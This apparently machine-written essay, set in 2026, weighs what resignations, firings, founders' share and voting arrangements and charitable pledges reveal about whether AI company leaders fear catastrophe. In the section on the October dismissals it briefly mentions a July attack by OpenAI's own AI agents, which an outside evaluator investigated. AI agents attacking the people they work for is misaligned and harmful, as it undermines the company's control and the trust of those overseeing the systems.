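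*Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026), a post on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, asks whether Coxon would have done more good by pressing his concerns inside the company. His interviews suggest an answer. He had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic that year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. He found its efforts earnest, and he told Mills that he had not seen it compromise safety to keep ahead. But he had come to think that no company could build such AI responsibly unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down. If that is right, winning an argument inside Anthropic would achieve little, and a public warning might achieve more.

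Leaving is better evidence of someone's beliefs than staying, however. Coxon's fear gave him a reason to leave despite his financial interest in staying, so his choice gives some idea of which was stronger. For most people who stay, the salary and shares favor the same choice as the wish to make AI safer, so it is harder to tell which motive matters more. *The Algorithmic Bridge* divides the companies' staff into people who think AI will kill everyone without them and people who think it will save everyone because of them. Members of both groups stay, as do others who mainly need the money.

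Staying in the job is even weaker evidence of a leader's beliefs than of a researcher's. A chief executive can change far more than a researcher can, and has good reason to fear that a successor would be less careful, but would also lose more power and standing by leaving. No founder or chief executive of a leading AI company seems to have resigned out of fear and then stopped building AI. But even worried leaders would rarely do this, so the fact that a particular leader hasn't is little evidence of how worried they are.

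### What insiders say about their bosses

Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", but that he hears "the same people express fear privately". Nolan reports that Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, replied in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". His colleague Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

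Coxon reports that leaders sound more frightened in private than in public, the opposite of what one would expect if the warnings were a sales pitch. He had also just given up his stake in Anthropic's share price, although Marks, who still worked there, may have had one.

But neither of them named an executive, repeated anyone's exact words or gave a probability. Coxon was fairly junior and had been at Anthropic for a few months at most, so it is unclear how many leaders he had heard. He had spent far longer at OpenAI, and his posts describe its staff as people who "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". That is hard to reconcile with his broader claim that "the people building AI" believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His evidence about private fear is probably strongest for Anthropic, and weak for Meta or xAI, where he had not worked.

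People may also adjust what they say in private to suit the colleague they are talking to. Vendrov's memory of an awkward lunch at Anthropic suggests that fear was the respectable attitude there, and a manager who wanted to keep worried researchers would have had reason to sound worried too. People also tend to confide in those who already agree with them. Coxon told ABC that conversations about the big risks came up perhaps a couple of times a week, no matter where in the company someone worked. Lambert thinks a substantial group of employees at the leading laboratories share Coxon's views, but also complains that they work with a "religious energy" that distorts their judgment.

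Anthropic's early hiring could explain Marks's observation about seniority. The founders gathered people who were worried about AI, and the earliest recruits are likely to be the most senior now. The pattern would then be real at Anthropic without holding anywhere else, and it would reflect how the company chose its staff rather than people growing more afraid as they learn more.

Suppose an observer thinks that a researcher like Coxon, at a company like Anthropic, would have an 80% chance of hearing private expressions of fear if its leaders were truly worried, and a 40% chance if they were not. Hearing them would then raise the observer's estimate that the leaders were worried from 50% to 67%, because the likelihood ratio is 2. Marks and Benton add less evidence than two independent witnesses would, because they work in the same place and were answering the same post. A named executive's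 diary or email to a spouse would be much better evidence.

### Earlier exits

People had left AI companies with warnings before Coxon did. None of those in the table ran a company.

| Person | Left | Likely cost at the time | Main reason given | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Google, 2023 | Small: he was 75, after a long career | To speak freely about the risks | Public warnings |
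| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, 2024 | Very large: most of his family's wealth | Lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly | Forecasting and public warnings |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, 2024 | Moderate: a senior post and unvested shares | OpenAI put products before safety | Similar work at Anthropic |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, 2026 | Unknown: a job and future shares | Several connected crises, and pressure on values | Poetry |

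Hinton is by far the most eminent of the four. He did much of the early work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, and later won a Nobel Prize. When he left Google in May 2023, he told The New York Times that companies should not scale AI up further "until they have understood whether they can control it" (Fortune, 2023). He had once thought general AI was decades away but no longer did. He has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10 to 20%. But a man of 75 may retire whatever he thinks of AI, and Mills presumes that the Google researchers who resigned over safety had already collected their shares. Hinton's conduct since leaving is better evidence of his beliefs than his exit, because he has kept warning that neural networks may be a disaster, when a scientist whose fame rests on them would ordinarily prefer to praise them.

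Kokotajlo took the biggest financial risk. He worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI and left in April 2024. The company's exit papers asked departing staff to promise not to criticize it, and those who refused could lose even their vested shares. Kokotajlo refused. The New York Times put the value of his shares at about $1.7 million, and he said they made up about 85% of his family's wealth. In May, after Vox published the terms, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares and released former employees from the promise, so Kokotajlo kept his shares.

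Kokotajlo's refusal is still evidence of his belief, because he expected to lose the money when he refused. It also meets Spence's test that the cost should be higher for people without the belief. Kokotajlo put his p(doom) at 70%. If he could sell the shares only after the danger had passed or struck, they were worth 30% of $1.7 million to him, or about $510,000. To someone with a p(doom) of 1%, they were worth about $1.68 million. A colleague who hated gagging clauses might have refused too, but few people would give up most of what they own for the right to criticize a former employer unless they expected to have something important to say.

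Leike had led OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI with Sutskever, and both resigned in the same week. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic later that month to do similar research, so he could expect new shares to replace some of those he lost. His move is good evidence that he trusted Anthropic more than OpenAI. It is weaker evidence of how likely he thought a catastrophe was, because he could have left simply because he felt that OpenAI was giving his team too few resources.

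Sharma gave up more of his career, since he planned to become "invisible" and study poetry. Tech Brew (2026) describes a two-page letter with footnotes in which he worried about "interconnected crises" beyond AI alone. According to PC Gamer, he also wrote that people at Anthropic "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He clearly thought something was badly wrong, but he did not single out an AI catastrophe in the letter, and a person may leave a demanding job to study poetry for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk.

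People in this industry also resign publicly over other matters. In the same week as Sharma, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI and explained in The New York Times that she objected to advertisements in ChatGPT. A public resignation is therefore a sign of strong disagreement with an employer, but observers have to rely on the person's own words to learn what the disagreement was about. Steven Adler, who had led safety work at OpenAI, left late in 2024 but didn't announce it until January, when he called the race to build AGI "a very risky gamble", according to Fortune (2025). The delay makes it less likely that he left for publicity.

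### The October dismissals

In October 2026 news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and called their conduct a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports their side. Korbak said managers objected to how he had communicated with METR, the nonprofit evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the July attack by its own agents. He said talking to METR was his job. The researchers' letter said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, while OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

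Coxon and Kokotajlo chose to give something up, whereas OpenAI dismissed these three researchers, so the size of the researchers' loss does not show how much they were willing to sacrifice. The relevant choice was their earlier decision about what to tell outsiders, and its value as evidence depends on how risky they thought it was. By their own account, they were doing their jobs and had little reason to expect dismissal, in which case they were not knowingly making a sacrifice. If OpenAI is right that they knowingly broke the rules, they may have risked their careers for something they cared about. That would be stronger evidence that they were worried, provided that safety was their motive.

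The dismissals were also an action by OpenAI's managers. Leaders who feared a catastrophe might be reluctant to fire people for talking to a safety evaluator, but they would also have reason to guard secrets strictly, because a leak might help others build dangerous systems. Without knowing what information changed hands, an observer should treat the dismissals as weak evidence of the managers' beliefs, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

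The firings may also weaken later evidence. In their letter, the three said they feared that the way the company had talked about their dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. If so, outsiders can infer less from the silence of staff who remain at OpenAI, and will hear less from them about what their leaders say in private.

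## Equity and voting control: Sam Altman and the Anthropic founders

Daniel Kokotajlo expected to lose most of his family's wealth when he left OpenAI. Sam Altman, its CEO, would lose no shares by leaving because he owns none directly. Anthropic's founders each own shares worth about $20 billion, and in 2026 they also gave themselves a majority of the shareholder votes. Neither arrangement is a good guide to how much these leaders fear AI, even though Altman appears to have given something up and the founders appear to have taken something.

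### Altman's missing shares

*Why investors want startup founders to own equity* (Goldman, Hays and Kopytoff, 2024) explains that almost every start-up chief executive receives shares from the first day. *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026) puts the company's staff at 4,000 and notes that Altman had no equity. His salary was $76,001 (Fortune, 2025).

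Altman has given two different explanations for not taking equity in OpenAI, and neither concerns catastrophic risk. He told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that he did the job because he loved it. A year later, on the *All-In* podcast, he said that OpenAI's board had needed a majority of directors with no financial interest in the company, and that he hadn't felt he needed the shares.

Altman has had small indirect holdings in OpenAI. In 2025 Fortune described a "quite insignificant" stake that he had once held through a venture fund linked to Y Combinator, his old incubator. In an interview that Vanity Fair published in October 2026, he said he still had a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old Y Combinator investment. He was already rich from investing in other companies, some of which gain when AI does well. They include Reddit, which licenses its users' posts to OpenAI, and Helion,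 which hopes to sell electricity from nuclear fusion.

In September 2024, Altman seemed about to receive a large stake in OpenAI. Fortune (2024) covered reports that the company might give him 7%, worth $10.5 billion at the $150 billion valuation it was then seeking. Altman denied any current plans for this, but the board's chairman, Bret Taylor, confirmed that directors had discussed giving him equity. Altman and his finance chief also told staff that investors were worried about his having none. OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, but no grant seems to have followed. Fore still put his stake at zero in February 2026, and *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (Dina, 2026) reports that he confirmed in the Vanity Fair interview that he held no direct equity.

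Going without a $10.5 billion stake is only a slightly bigger sacrifice for someone who isn't worried about catastrophe than for someone who is. If a catastrophe would make the shares worthless, their expected value is about $10.4 billion to someone with a p(doom) of 1% and $7.9 billion to someone with a p(doom) of 25%. Either sum is far more than most people could spend. Altman says there is no more "stuff" he wants, so even the larger sum may mean little to him. Also, nobody has shown that OpenAI formally offered him the stake.

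Altman's decision not to take shares is weak evidence about whether he fears AI. The board's need for disinterested directors would have been reason enough for someone with no such fear, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The most favorable explanation is that he was worried and refused shares so that money could not distort his judgment about safety. He now calls the choice a mistake, and told Vanity Fair that people found it a "big trust-destroying thing" and that he wished he had simply taken the stock. His regret is about how the choice looked, which suggests that protecting his judgment was not the main purpose.

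Altman still has a lot to gain from building AI. When the interviewer asked whether he did the job for power, he said that "would be closer to true", and added that he wanted the most interesting and impactful job in the world and hoped to leave a mark. All of these count toward G, the private gain in the founder's decision rule.

Altman's lack of shares has more bearing on how far to trust his words. A chief executive with a $10 billion stake would profit directly by saying whatever raises the share price. Altman had no such stake when his warnings about AI softened after 2015, so his own shareholding cannot explain the change. But he was raising money from investors during those years, which gave him much the same reason to sound reassuring. He also risks less money than a shareholder would when he makes some promises. For example, he told Vanity Fair that OpenAI would put its mission first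 even if its share price fell a lot after a listing, but such a fall would hardly affect his own fortune.

### Why a frightened founder can keep every share

Neither refusing shares nor owning many of them is good evidence of whether a leader fears catastrophe. A large shareholding is a bet that AI will succeed, but extinction would make shares in other companies just as worthless, so fear of extinction gives a leader no reason to switch to them.

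Suppose a founder has $20 billion of shares in an AI company and could exchange them for a fund of other companies' shares. The founder expects that, if humanity survives the next ten years, the AI shares will be worth $60 billion and the fund $40 billion. The expected values are then

AI shares: (1 − p) × $60 billion

Fund: (1 − p) × $40 billion

where p is the founder's probability of extinction. At 1%, the AI shares are worth $59.4 billion and the fund $39.6 billion. At 25%, they are worth $45 billion and $30 billion. The AI shares are worth one and a half times as much as the fund in both cases, so p has no effect on the choice between them.

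Founders who fear AI may have more reason to keep their shares than those who don't. People who fear AI usually expect it to become extremely powerful, and if it does so without disaster, the companies that built it could be worth a fortune. Someone who expects AI to disappoint has good reason to sell, but little reason to fear it.

A disaster that most people survive would be different, because governments might respond by closing the AI companies, which would wipe out their shares but leave the fund intact. In the example, the founder should switch to the fund if the chance of this, assuming humanity survives, is more than one in three. Selling could therefore mean that a founder fears a survivable disaster or simply doubts the company. Greg Brockman's decision to keep his OpenAI stake is compatible with almost any view of extinction risk.

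### How Anthropic's founders keep control

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, contains the first full public version of its prospectus, the document that describes a company to possible buyers of its shares. The prospectus sets out who would control the company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

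The company has five kinds of share, which separate votes from money.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
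| F | A company owned by seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects most of the directors | No |

Shareholders decide ordinary proposals and elect three of the seven directors in the general vote, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The seven founders first vote among themselves on how to use the Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the general vote. If four of them agree, they cast all of the share's votes together and win even if every other shareholder opposes them. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) adds that issuing more stock cannot dilute the founders' majority.

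The seven are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Ben Mann has no say over the share, although he left OpenAI with the group and Anthropic called him a co-founder as recently as 14 October (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*).

Each of Anthropic's seven founders owns about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a charitable fund, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares. Each founder therefore owned about 1.4% of the company before the public sale, and the seven together owned about 10%.

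The trust elects the other four directors and can remove them. In October, four of its five trustee seats were filled, by the global health executive Neil "Buddy" Shah, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Anthropic intends the trustees to have no financial interest in the company. They choose their own successors and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that they have no authority over daily management or strategy. They exercise power by choosing most of the board, which supervises the executives and can replace them.

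The founders' control has no fixed end date. A founder leaves the group by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being dismissed from it for "cause", but can dispose of 98% of their shares and keep a say. Founders can also confidentially name and rank their successors. The Class F share disappears only after the group has had fewer than three members for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the directors will then divide into three groups serving three-year terms, which makes a takeover slower. The trust's right to elect most directors has no expiry date.

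### Protection, power or habit

Founders who thought their technology could kill everyone would not want shareholders to force them to release it early. Anthropic gives roughly this reason for giving its founders voting control. In its filing, it called the seven founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and warned investors that its decisions might reduce the value of their shares. *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (Ya Libnan, 2026) quotes the warning in full, along with Anthropic's statement that it has gone without image and video generators to save computing power for research and safety.

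People who like being in charge would want the same votes. The seven founders own a tenth of the company but hold a majority of its general vote. They can keep that majority after disposing of nearly all their shares, and they can choose who inherits it. If they only wanted to restrain investors, the trust could already do much of that. Under Delaware law, a company can't merge without its board's approval, so directors chosen by the trust could have refused to sell the company even without Class F shares. The founders also gained a board seat. Before the sale, one class of investors elected its own director (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*), and that seat is now one of the three that the founders control.

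Under the terms before the public sale, a large enough majority of investors could end the trust, as Fortune (2026) reported in June. Founder control may help to fix this weakness, since founders with most of the votes are better placed to defend the trust, but it also makes it easier for them to overpower the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. Whether this makes anyone safer depends on whether the founders or the trustees turn out to have better judgment.

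Founder control may also need no special explanation. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of stock, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. The share was 41% among all new listings, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Investors have not obviously suffered, since technology companies with more than one class of stock have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years.

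Founders of the most sought-after companies can ask for more voting control than the average founder, because investors will accept it. Suppose 80% of founders in Anthropic's position who were worried about catastrophic risk would take a majority of the votes, as would 70% of those who weren't. Taking a majority would then have a likelihood ratio of about 1.14, which would raise a 50% estimate that the founders are worried to 53%.

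### What Meta's founder also has

Mark Zuckerberg has been dismissive about AI catastrophe for ten years, and he controls his company more tightly than Amodei does. Most of his Meta shares carry ten votes each, so he has a majority of the votes although he owns about an eighth of the company. Meta spent years resisting shareholders who raised concerns about children's safety, then agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over the issue. A founder protected from shareholders can put safety ahead of profit, but can also ignore shareholders who ask for more safety.

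Musk also kept control of SpaceX for himself when it went public in 2026. Since both a sceptic and a man who warns of extinction have chosen to keep control, only the ways in which Anthropic's arrangement differs could be evidence of fear.

| | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the general vote | Any four of the seven founders | Zuckerberg |
| Who elects most directors | Trustees meant to have no financial interest | Zuckerberg |
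| Who could dismiss an unwilling chief executive | A board on which the trust's directors are the majority | Nobody, in practice |
| What ends founder control | Fewer than three members left for 90 days | Zuckerberg parting with enough of his high-vote shares |

The most telling difference is that Anthropic's founders gave outsiders a majority on the board. Someone who wanted power for its own sake would hate to let others dismiss him, but someone who feared his own mistakes, or what a fortune might do to his judgment, would have a reason to. The founders also made this choice early. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, presents the trust as a way to commit the company to safety while still earning profits for investors.

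There are reasons to discount the trust as evidence that Anthropic's founders worry about catastrophic risk. Anthropic picked the first trustees, who chose their successors, and the trustees must give advance notice of new appointments to a board committee that includes Daniela Amodei. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, and the trustees' backgrounds in health, security, banking and physics support his view. Such people may be good at noticing recklessness or political danger, but they would depend on Anthropic's own researchers to tell them whether a model was misaligned. The trust may also have helped Anthropic recruit people who cared about safety, which would be useful even to a founder who wasn't worried.

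Sharing control among seven people is weaker evidence. It distinguishes Amodei from Musk, who wanted initial control of OpenAI for himself in 2017. Amodei has one vote in seven, and even with his sister he needs two more founders for a majority. But a group can want power as much as one person can, and friends who have worked together for years may agree on most things.

The Anthropic founders have shared power more than they have bound themselves. Directors can defend almost any decision as "balancing" three sets of interests, and Anthropic has already dropped its commitment to stop alone if necessary. The trust is entitled to advance notice of certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, but this does not let it veto them. The founders could have bound themselves more tightly by giving the trustees the right to halt a training run.

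Nobody has yet tested whether Anthropic's founders would accept removal, and OpenAI's history is a reason not to assume they would. In June 2023 Altman said it was important that the board could fire him. The board fired him that November. Although he had neither shares nor special votes, he was back within five days, after most of the staff had threatened to leave. Most of the directors who had removed him then lost their seats. Amodei's colleagues might be just as loyal to him, so the trustees may have less power in a crisis than they do on paper.

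Suppose, after these discounts, that 20% of worried founders and 10% of unworried ones would give outsiders this much power. That ratio of 2 would raise a 50% estimate to 67%. This is higher than the founders' 50.1%, but it supports only the broad belief that AI is too important to leave to ordinary shareholders. A founder who mainly feared dictators or hackers would have had the same reason to set up the trust.

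### How the prospectus treats the danger

Mowshowitz, who takes extinction risk very seriously, thinks Anthropic plays down the danger "quite a lot" in the filing, as well as its own willingness to pay for safety. In his reading, the company mentions existential risk only briefly, treats most alignment problems as ordinary engineering and tries to sound as much like a normal company as possible.

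Business journalists had a different impression. Lichtenberg opened with the warnings of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and the Reuters reporters whose article KSL carried remarked that few public companies claim to have humanity's future at stake. Mowshowitz was comparing the prospectus with what Amodei says elsewhere, including his 25%, and it is mild by that standard. The reporters found it alarming because they were comparing it with other prospectuses.

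Securities law and the share sale both favour a short, flat warning. In the United States, investors can sue a company if its registration statement misstates or leaves out something important, and the directors and the executives who sign it can be liable too. Lawyers therefore want every serious risk mentioned, but a sentence or two is enough, and extinction would leave no investors to sue. The company and its banks also had a reason to keep the warning brief, because they were trying to sell about $81 billion of shares to the public. Their lawyers and bankers would probably have settled on a similar warning whether the founders' real p(doom) was 1% or 40%, so its brevity is very little evidence that the founders are less afraid than they claim.

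It is better evidence about the theory that AI executives use fear as marketing. If Anthropic's leaders believed that talk of extinction made investors pay more, they had good reason to put it at the front of this document. According to Mowshowitz, they did the reverse. They do not seem to have expected fear to help sell shares, though they might still use the same warnings to attract researchers or influence governments.

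Mowshowitz also highlighted two statements Anthropic made to investors about its plans. The company said it would lose to its rivals if it failed to achieve recursive self-improvement, which Evan Hubinger had named as his main worry in September. It also repeated that it would slow down only if the whole industry did. Both statements fit the race argument, but an ambitious company with no fear of catastrophe could also have made them. Because investors can sue over a misleading account of the business, these statements are stronger evidence of Anthropic's intentions than Amodei's essays are.

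## Giving money away: from Musk's 2015 grant to the Anthropic founders' pledge

Founders have good reasons to keep their shares whether or not they fear AI, but if they give money away, the cause they choose may reveal what worries them. In 2015 Elon Musk gave a tiny part of his fortune to research on AI safety. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away most of their fortunes but have not settled on a cause. Musk's gift is therefore better evidence of a fear of AI, even though the founders' promise is thousands of times larger.

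### Musk's grant

Musk promised the Future of Life Institute $10 million in January 2015, four months before Sam Altman emailed him about starting a laboratory. The institute had just published an open letter calling for research on keeping AI safe, and many prominent researchers had signed it. Musk said he agreed with them, and Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, quotes his reason for giving: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important."

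Forbes put Musk's fortune at $11.9 billion that February, according to Fox Business' *What Is Elon Musk's Net Worth?* The gift was about 0.08% of that, equivalent to $168 for a household with $200,000. It may have cost him even less, because Inside Philanthropy's *Musk Foundation* lists it as a grant from his foundation, and money in a foundation already belongs to charity.

Nearly 300 teams applied. The institute chose 37 and planned to give them about $7 million over up to three years, keeping the remaining $4 million of Musk's programme for later. Some teams worked on how AI systems could learn what people want by watching them, and one studied how to keep the interests of superintelligent systems in line with human values. Others studied autonomous weapons or the effect of AI on the economy. Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) reports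 that institutes at the two universities shared £1 million.

About $1.2 million of the $7 million came from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker. In its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), Open Philanthropy judged four projects particularly likely to help the field grow. It thought nine more were promising and would probably not have happened without the programme. It had also become more concerned that some researchers would relabel work they had planned anyway as safety research. Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, was one of the reviewers who had helped choose the projects.

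A small gift can be good evidence of a belief if hardly anyone without the belief would choose that cause. Rich people who don't fear AI give to hospitals and universities, but very few people were paying for AI safety research in 2015. Suppose 5% of billionaires who put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more would have made a gift like Musk's, compared with 1% of other billionaires. The likelihood ratio is then 5, and a 50% estimate that Musk was in the first group rises to 83%. But someone who put the risk at only 2% could also have spared 0.08% of a fortune. If 2.5% of other billionaires would have made such a gift, the ratio falls to 2 and the estimate rises only to 67%.

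The grant is still better evidence that Musk feared misalignment than his part in founding OpenAI is. His rivalry with Google doesn't explain the grant well, because research on aligning AI with human values would do little to stop Google from winning.

### What Musk has given since

Musk later gave OpenAI more than he had given the institute, but much less is known about any other support for AI safety. His foundation names safe AI as one of its causes. *The Economist* examined the foundation's tax filings from July 2020 to the end of 2024. An Italian version of its article, *La falsa beneficenza di Elon Musk* (2026), describes about $1 billion of grants. More than 58% went to The Foundation, a nonprofit that builds schools and is run by Musk's own staff. Almost 10% went to donor-advised funds, and the rest went to various causes, including sea turtles and spinal medicine.

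The pattern continued in 2025. *Elon Musk spends about an hour a week on his $16 billion foundation* (Tronco, 2026) reports that the foundation gave away nearly $400 million that year, more than $310 million of it to The Foundation. Neither article mentions a gift for AI safety, but neither lists every grant, and a donor-advised fund can make grants without publicly disclosing which donor suggested them.

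Musk's fortune had grown to about $812 billion by November 2026. To give the same share of his fortune as he did in 2015, he would have to give about $680 million, more than his foundation gave to all causes in 2025.

The foundation has also been slow to spend. American law generally requires a private foundation to pay out about 5% of its investments each year, but allows another year to make up any shortfall. According to *The Economist*, which examined four years, Musk's foundation needed the extra year each time and was still about $400 million behind at the end of 2024. This is odd for someone who told Senator Cruz that AI might annihilate humanity within five to ten years, because money meant to prevent a disaster has to be spent before it happens.

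But Musk has a low opinion of charity in general. He regards his companies as his main contribution to humanity, and has said it is "very difficult to give money away for the reality of goodness". Someone with that view would give slowly even if he still feared AI, so Musk's giving since 2015 is only weak evidence that his fear has faded.

### The Anthropic founders' pledge

In his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to donate "80% of our wealth". The company's October prospectus, as quoted in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026), describes a narrower pledge of "80% of their personal equity in Anthropic to philanthropic causes". This wording leaves out anything the founders own or earn elsewhere, but the difference matters little at present because Anthropic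 shares probably make up nearly all their wealth.

At the $83 a share the public paid in November, 80% of the seven founders' shares were worth about $112 billion, or $16 billion per founder. The pledge does not bind them. Canelakes (2026) notes in *Voluntary, revocable* that the prospectus describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent and leaves the timing, amounts and recipients open. She reports no payment under the pledge so far. The terms of the share sale prevent the founders from selling for up to a year, although they may be able to sell some shares after about six months.

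Nobody outside the group knows how much will go to AI safety, and the founders may not have decided. Amodei's essay is the best guide to what they had in mind. He mentions the pledge in the section on lost jobs and inequality, not in the separate section on AI systems that turn against people. He argues there that wealthy people have an obligation to help, and a few paragraphs later he warns of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". His stated reason for the pledge is therefore extreme inequality in a future where humanity survives.

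Other evidence makes a safety gift more likely. AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) notes that many Anthropic founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most useful ways to give and favours causes such as AI safety and global health. Amodei was also interested in charity long before he was rich. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Amodei and Jared Kaplan spent a car journey as doctoral students discussing which causes did the most good. This makes the pledge look more sincere, but also suggests he might have made a similar one if he had become rich in another industry.

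Canelakes lists three gifts from Anthropic itself, separate from the founders' pledge: $50 million for charities around San Francisco, $200 million for studying and addressing the effects of AI on jobs, and $150 million for a fellowship that places young workers in nonprofits. None of this money is for preventing a catastrophe. Anthropic's public benefit fund could support nonprofits or send money directly to groups of people, including workers affected by AI, but the company has not announced when payments will start.

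The founders could reply that their personal money should go to something else because Anthropic already does safety research. That is reasonable if the company's researchers are the best people for the job, but it would not explain a failure to pay for outside checks, which a company cannot provide for itself.

### Generosity without fear

Leaders who worry less about catastrophe have made similar promises. Mark Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, said in 2015 that they would give away 99% of their Facebook shares during their lives, a larger proportion than Anthropic's founders promised. A year later, Zuckerberg called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical". Much of the couple's giving has gone to medical research.

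In 2024 Altman signed the Giving Pledge, which Musk had signed in 2012. Its wealthy signatories commit to giving away most of their money during their lives or in their wills. Altman has also paid for research on basic income, meaning regular payments with no conditions. The main study gave 1,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years. He has linked the idea to a future in which AI does much of today's work. Anyone who plans for that future expects very powerful AI, as most people who fear a catastrophe do, but also expects people to be alive to receive the payments. The study is therefore good evidence that Altman took mass unemployment seriously, but almost no evidence of how likely he thought a catastrophe was.

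A pledge to give generously is therefore weak evidence of fear. Suppose 30% of worried founders in the Anthropic founders' position would make the 80% pledge, compared with 20% of unworried ones. Worried founders would then be 1.5 times as likely to pledge, so the pledge would raise the estimated probability that Anthropic's founders are worried from 50% to 60%. The worried might pledge more often because effective altruism encourages both large gifts and concern about AI. An observer who already knows about the founders' ties to the movement should raise the estimate by less, to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

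### Amount, sacrifice and payment

The size of a gift can be a poor measure of what the giver loses. If Anthropic's founders each gave away $16 billion, each would have about $4 billion left and live much as before. A household with $200,000 that gave away the same share, 80%, would have only $40,000 left for emergencies and old age.

| Gift or promise | Amount | Share of wealth | Paid? | Cause |
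|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's 2015 grant | $10 million | 0.08% | Yes | AI safety |
| Musk Foundation's giving in 2025 | Nearly $400 million | 0.05% | Yes, from money already in the foundation | Mostly Musk's school nonprofit |
| Anthropic founders' pledge | $112 billion | 80% of their Anthropic shares | None reported | Undecided |

Tax relief reduces the cost further. Lin (2026), in *We may never find out where it goes*, reports an example from the law professor Ray Madoff: a donor gives away $100 million of shares that originally cost nothing. The donor avoids tax on the gain and may also deduct the full $100 million from taxable income, within limits. Suppose the tax rate is 24% on the gain and 35% on other income. Selling the shares would leave the donor with $76 million, while giving them away would save $35 million in other taxes, so the gift would cost the donor $41 million.

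Founders' shares usually cost them very little, so they gain more from this rule than most donors. *The Economist* found that the shares in Musk's foundation had an accounting value of about $5.7 million at the end of 2024 and a market value of about $14 billion. Musk gave the foundation $8 billion of Tesla shares in 2021 and 2022, when he would otherwise have faced enormous tax bills. Tax can explain when a donor gives shares away, but not why they choose AI safety over another charity.

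A donor can also take the tax benefit before any working charity receives the money. In November 2017 Zuckerberg gave Facebook shares worth nearly $1.9 billion to his own foundation, but kept the right to vote them and decide when to sell. Anthropic's founders could also use private foundations or donor-advised funds, and their special share would let them keep control of the company's general vote. In his essay Amodei wrote that people at the front of the AI boom should be willing to give away "both their wealth and their power", but the pledge covers only their wealth.

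Until the founders pay, their pledge is weak evidence of what they believe, because breaking it would embarrass them but nobody could sue. Many well-meaning people fail to keep such promises. Of the original Giving Pledge signers who have died, only about 36% had given away half their wealth as promised.

When the founders pay also matters. The restriction on their share sales could last until November 2027, after the 6 to 12 months in Amodei's September 2026 warning about AI swarms have passed. Banks commonly ask for such restrictions, so accepting one doesn't show how worried the founders are. Their actions once they can sell will be more informative. The Future of Life Institute spent $46 million in 2025, according to its *Finances*, so 1% of the pledge would cover 24 years of spending at that rate. A founder who expected danger soon could pay that 1% early and the rest later.

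### Reputation, influence and guilt

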